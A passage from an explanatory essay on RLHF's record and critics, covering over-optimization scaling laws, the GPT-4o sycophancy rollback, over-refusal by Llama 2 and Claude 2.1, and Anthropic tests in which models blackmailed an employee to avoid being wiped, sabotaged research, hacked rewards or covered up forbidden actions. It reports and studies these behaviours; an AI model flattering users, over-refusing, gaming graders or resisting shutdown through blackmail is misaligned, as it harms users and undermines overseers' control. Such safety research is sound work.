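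Christiano also argued that a delay might not have helped. If people underestimate AI for longer, they may invest more suddenly once they realize their mistake, making progress faster and more abrupt. Safety researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used the argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, leaving hardly any bottleneck to slow progress later. Many safety researchers now also expect that AI could soon improve itself through better software alone, in which case using up the spare hardware early did not improve safety. Marks, who defends most of Christiano's reasoning, concedes that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

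### What safety gained in the meantime

If others would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it did less good and less harm. He replies that doing the work sooner and differently matters. That is fair, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits, and it would be cheating to count an earlier start only as a gain for safety.

The main gain was supposed to be an earlier start on debate, amplification and similar methods, but Christiano admits that this went worse than he planned. He had expected these methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He calls this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact. Ngo says of the successor to RLHF that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He says that Anthropic,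 for instance, handed more and more of the evaluation to AI models instead of finding principled ways for people to verify it.

Christiano estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thinks a better criticism of people like him is that they helped train large language models at all. On Habryka's figures, the speedup is more like one or two months. Even that would be worth it if RLHF taught researchers something essential about supervising AI, but not if they would have learned the same things a little later from somebody else's product.

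### Which flaws RLHF can outgrow

The value of a first step also depends on how far one can go in that direction. Developers can address some of RLHF's flaws by recruiting more representative raters, giving them more time and information, screening out those who supply malicious data, and testing reward models more thoroughly. They can also train a model against the tricks people use to make it misbehave.

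Other flaws are fundamental, meaning developers have to avoid them or compensate with methods other than RLHF. People can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and a model can mislead them into approving bad work. No reward model is perfect, so over-optimization remains a danger. Even a model that received the right reward every time in training may behave badly in new situations.

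A single reward model also can't represent disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B. The formula for comparisons fits this with a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, the same as if every rater mildly preferred A. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, RLHF multiplies the odds of A by e^4.05, or about 58. The trained model then gives A 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer B and the reward model fits the data perfectly.

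Even with these limits, RLHF could still be one layer of protection among several. The limits are a bigger problem for anyone who hoped RLHF would be enough than for Christiano, who wanted it as a base for methods that would help people judge difficult work.

### Imitation and conditioning as alternatives

Some safety researchers think that RLHF is less safe than what it replaced. People can get useful work from a base model by conditioning, which means giving it a context in which a useful continuation is likely. The model's probabilities then reflect how text in the world continues. RLHF replaces them with something like a rating of how good each continuation is, by a standard that nobody can inspect. They argue that a predictor's errors aren't aimed at anything, whereas the distortions that RLHF introduces could add up to a goal.

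In a thought experiment that illustrates this worry, developers attach a probe to a model's internals to detect whether it is being truthful, then train the model to pass the probe. They train a second model only to copy the first one's answers. The two models give identical answers, but only the first has learned to register as truthful on the probe, so the probe is more reliable on the second.

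Christiano thinks the claim is probably false if we compare equally useful models, though he is uncertain. He says that most of the changes that worry people already appear with SFT, and that some forms of conditioning are worse. Asking a base model to continue a text by a future superhuman AI seems to him far more dangerous than training it to imitate people in a laboratory. But he accepts that RLHF may teach a model to produce whatever makes evaluators approve, including by manipulating them.

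Ideal RLHF is mathematically a kind of conditioning, which narrows the disagreement. If a judge marks an answer y as good with a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β), then by Bayes' rule the starting model's answers, conditional on the judge's approval, have probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). This is exactly the ideal result of RLHF. In the earlier example, RLHF raised the share of formatted answers from 20% to 40%. A judge who approves every formatted answer and 37% of the plain ones produces the same figure, because 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37) is about 0.40. Any extra danger therefore has to come from a bad reward, from pushing too hard towards it, or from real training falling short of the ideal. A hidden goal could enter in the last of these ways, and whether one does is a question for experiments.

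### Work that developers would do anyway

A more practical objection is that RLHF isn't neglected. Companies need it for their products, so product teams will develop it, and safety researchers should work on the problems it leaves unsolved, such as models that learn to win approval instead of doing what people want. This is a good argument about what to work on today, even if Christiano was right about 2017, when few people were interested in RLHF. But it has exceptions. For example, a product team has little reason to pursue an extremely low error rate in a reward model, even though that matters if a single failure could be a disaster.

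Other people see commercial appeal as an advantage. An "alignment tax" is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. If a method also makes the system more useful, the tax is negative, and companies will adopt it without a law or an appeal to conscience. On this view, AI development will go ahead at full speed regardless, so the methods most likely to protect anyone are the ones developers want for their own reasons. RLHF is the standard example, since the same training that makes a chatbot pleasant can teach it not to explain how to make anthrax.

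But a negative tax is also a capabilities externality. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and argues that the main danger is the power superintelligent AI would give whoever uses it, rather than an AI escaping control. If so, making AI more obedient doesn't remove the danger, and much alignment work speeds progress towards it. People who mainly fear misaligned AI have more reason to welcome a negative tax, if the method still works on the systems they fear.

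### The dispute over the word "alignment"

Jessica Dai's 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that alignment work at AI companies often becomes "product development in disguise". She says RLHF seems almost exactly tailored to building better products, and compares it to the focus groups long used in marketing. The values the companies chose, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, suit a chatbot but have no obvious connection to preventing a catastrophe. She also thinks the training teaches models to sound good. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude would have used a racial slur, but when she asked them to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they gave her "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and diligent.

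Dai comes close to Lambert's description of RLHF as a performance tool, though Lambert is far happier about it. Unlike Christiano's other critics, she thinks much of the talk about extinction is hype that helps sell AI. Her evidence is mostly that the favoured research directions suit the companies so well. That is a reason for suspicion, but she acknowledges that a profitable method can still reduce a risk.

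Critics on the safety forums object to calling today's models "aligned" for a different reason. They see alignment as a question of what AI will do to society, and deny that one can measure it as a trait of a single model. They argue that RLHF will make almost any model look aligned, because it trains the model to avoid actions that people recognise as bad. One critic says that developers can use RLHF to train a model that removes spambots or to train a more persuasive spambot, and that the second is easier. The reply is that a model's habits do affect society, since millions of people use it and some of them want to do harm.

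The word still has both meanings in 2026. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes newer models as more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but finds the improvement too small given the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article itself considers some of the biggest problems far from solved.

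Ngo has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry. Safety researchers had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and he thinks the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning as they carried out the plan. Researchers at OpenAI joined WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet, partly because they thought looking things up might make the model more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

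Ngo objects that researchers relied on guesses about what would otherwise have happened, which are hard to check and easy to skew to justify taking the job one already wants. He doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world. Marks agrees that the line between alignment and capabilities is artificial, but he wants a careful count of the benefits before he calls the result a failure. In his view, many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so progress on alignment was always going to help sell those products. Ngo answers that such a count would depend on the same unreliable guesses.

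## Whether training for usefulness also makes models safer

Researchers can test what RLHF does to a model, though they can't test how the years before ChatGPT would have gone without it. If RLHF is a neutral tool, its failures should disappear once companies use it better, but safety researchers expect some to remain.

### Blame for over-cautious models

In 2023, people often asked Meta's Llama 2 Chat how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a program. The model refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being", then listed tools for managing processes, including the `kill` command. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to help a user stop the Python programs on their own server. Many people complained that such models had been through "too much RLHF".

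Lambert argues in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, that this blame is misplaced. RLHF was central to how these models learned to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but the developers' data and guidelines set the balance between caution and helpfulness. The standing instructions a company gives its model also played a part. In his lecture on RLHF's bad reputation, Lambert adds that developers were overly cautious in that period, and that safety was one of the things they could really steer with RLHF.

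The RLHF objective supports Lambert's view because it is the same whatever behavior is rewarded. In the earlier example, an extra point of reward raised the share of well-formatted answers from 20% to 65%. It would have done the same for refusals to give a bomb recipe if they had also started at 20%.

The same arithmetic shows how over-refusal could come from data. Suppose a starting model refuses the Linux question 5% of the time. Its raters saw many violent requests containing the word "kill" and hardly any innocent ones, so the reward model gives refusals an extra point wherever the word appears. With β = 0.2, refusing gets a weight of 0.05 × e⁵ ≈ 7.42 and helping gets 0.95, so the trained model refuses 89% of the time. If the developers add enough innocent uses of "kill" that the extra point goes to helping, the same training lowers the refusal rate to about 0.04%. Lambert says the accepted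 remedy is to change the training data, and that such refusals have become less prominent over time.

But a method that treats formatting and refusals alike can still favour answers that look true over answers that are true. If raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, the model can't learn the difference from their comparisons. And if 60% of them preferred a confident falsehood to a hedged truth, training could magnify that majority, as it did with the divided raters, until the model gave the falsehood almost every time. Better guidelines help only with what raters can notice. Lambert accepts much of this. He calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward is itself a learned model.

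### Measuring over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these judgements to train smaller stand-in reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a stand-in alone and tracked the gold score.

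They did this with PPO and with a simpler method called best-of-n, which takes n answers from the model and keeps the one the stand-in scores highest. With both methods, the stand-in's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The improvement in the gold score, R, closely follows

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

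reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the stand-in. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Going twice the ideal distance therefore wipes out the whole improvement. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict what would happen up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

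Random error in the stand-in can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Some answers then score high only because of the noise, and the real share of any gain is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of the gain is real, so more optimization would be wasteful but never make things worse. The stand-ins must have had more troublesome errors, such as overrating certain kinds of answer that training could then find. Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores those tokens highly.

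Larger stand-ins and more comparisons both helped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much extra data helps, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Its results fit a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so extra data seems to bring slow improvement.

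Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Lambert writes in his textbook that a heavier penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance, which contradicts their finding, though they warn that their result may depend on their settings. If they are right, developers still need to know when to stop training, and they can't learn this from the reward they are optimizing.

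The gold model is correct by definition, so this experiment measures only the gap between raters and a model of those raters. Lambert describes a similar test that Anthropic ran with real human preferences. Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of the data and optimized against one. After about 150,000 training samples, the gains stopped carrying over to the other. But both halves came from the same pool of raters, so the test would not have detected any bias those raters shared. Neither test measures the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them.

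### The GPT-4o episode

That second gap caused problems in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added fresher data and a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Lambert says more firmly that the thumbs signal overpowered the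 main rewards, and his intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve.

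OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would refine its training techniques to steer the model away from flattery.

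A more accurate reward model might not have helped, because the users in the trial did like the answers. The writer of the newsletter jasmi.news attributes the failure to a conflict between OpenAI's product goals and its users' interests, and between what people say they want from AI and what they reward with a click. The writer doesn't blame the model, because OpenAI was able to make GPT-4o less flattering and soon did. This fits Lambert's view that companies' choices are to blame. The trial also gives reason to doubt that commercial appeal will bring safety, because users preferred the version that served them worse.

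Lambert agrees with safety researchers that sycophancy is misalignment. He expects the alignment goals of RLHF to become more important again, relative to style and performance, as the consequences become more serious.

Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, but they would have a harder time catching a model that behaves well in familiar conversations and badly elsewhere. The safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose analogy jasmi.news retells, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion dollars and must hire an adult to manage it. Some applicants care about the child, some want only the child's approval and some plan to steal the money, and the child can't design an interview that tells them apart.

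### Whether good behaviour carries over

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own. In one, a model reads company emails showing that it is about to be wiped and that the employee in charge is having an affair. Models, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed the employee.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mainly to a gap in safety training. Most of Claude 4's training in being helpful, honest and harmless was chat-based RLHF without tool use. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one of the dilemmas, it misbehaved considerably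 more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

They then compared ways of closing the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, and the researchers believe this model was a poor guide to right behaviour in such settings. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

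A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice, worked just as well. This is the most encouraging result, because advising someone in a chat is very different from acting alone with access to a company's email. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate went back up to 19%.

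Training a model on near copies of a test can also make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't seen them.

Training on material less similar to the test situations also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tools to the model's chat-based safety exercises also helped it improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

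Anthropic got these gains from data designed to produce them, not as a by-product of making Claude more useful. Most of the comparisons used SFT, although the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. So post-training can improve behaviour in new situations, but Claude 4's chat-based RLHF didn't. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Lambert considers such reward hacking, in which models exploit graders and tests instead of doing the task, the current form of over-optimization.

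Training that produces the right behaviour may not determine a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how each was supposed to behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could still generalize to different values. Good answers in the fine-tuning examples are therefore weak evidence of how a model will act elsewhere.

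In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By the time of the update, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. If Lindsey is right, Lambert's hunch that all data work becomes a kind of character training needs a qualification, because the character may not show up outside the situations the data covers.

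### Telling safety gains from capability gains

A model can score better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens. The title means presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a general capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. In the table, a higher benchmark score always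 means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
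| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text-based games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

MT-Bench and Arena measure how well models match people's preferences, which preference tuning aims to improve. More capable models also do better on them, so a higher score on either is little evidence of safety in particular. Sycophancy worsened as models became more capable, and the correlation was almost the same in base models, at −0.66, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

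But the method compares different models, so it can't show how training changes any one of them. If RLHF raised every model's safety score by ten points, the rankings and correlations would stay the same. So although *Safetywashing* is evidence against using certain benchmarks to measure safety, it isn't evidence that RLHF fails to improve safety.

One of its results does compare models before and after post-training. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. RLHF is not the only difference between chat and base models, but the higher error is a loss of honesty that a chatbot's popularity wouldn't reveal.

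Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work only on problems that greater capability will not solve. They also reject the idea that more capable models are safer overall, pointing out that such models contain more knowledge useful for making weapons.

Training one model and measuring both its safety and its capabilities separates the two kinds of gain more cleanly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents devised post-training methods that significantly reduced each problem while largely preserving the model's general capability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods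 from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

These gains probably don't come from greater general capability, so post-training can make a model safer in its own right. But the agents could work this way only because each problem already had public benchmarks they could use to check whether a fix had succeeded. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let errors through. Christiano had wanted RLHF to be a first step towards handling those harder tasks.
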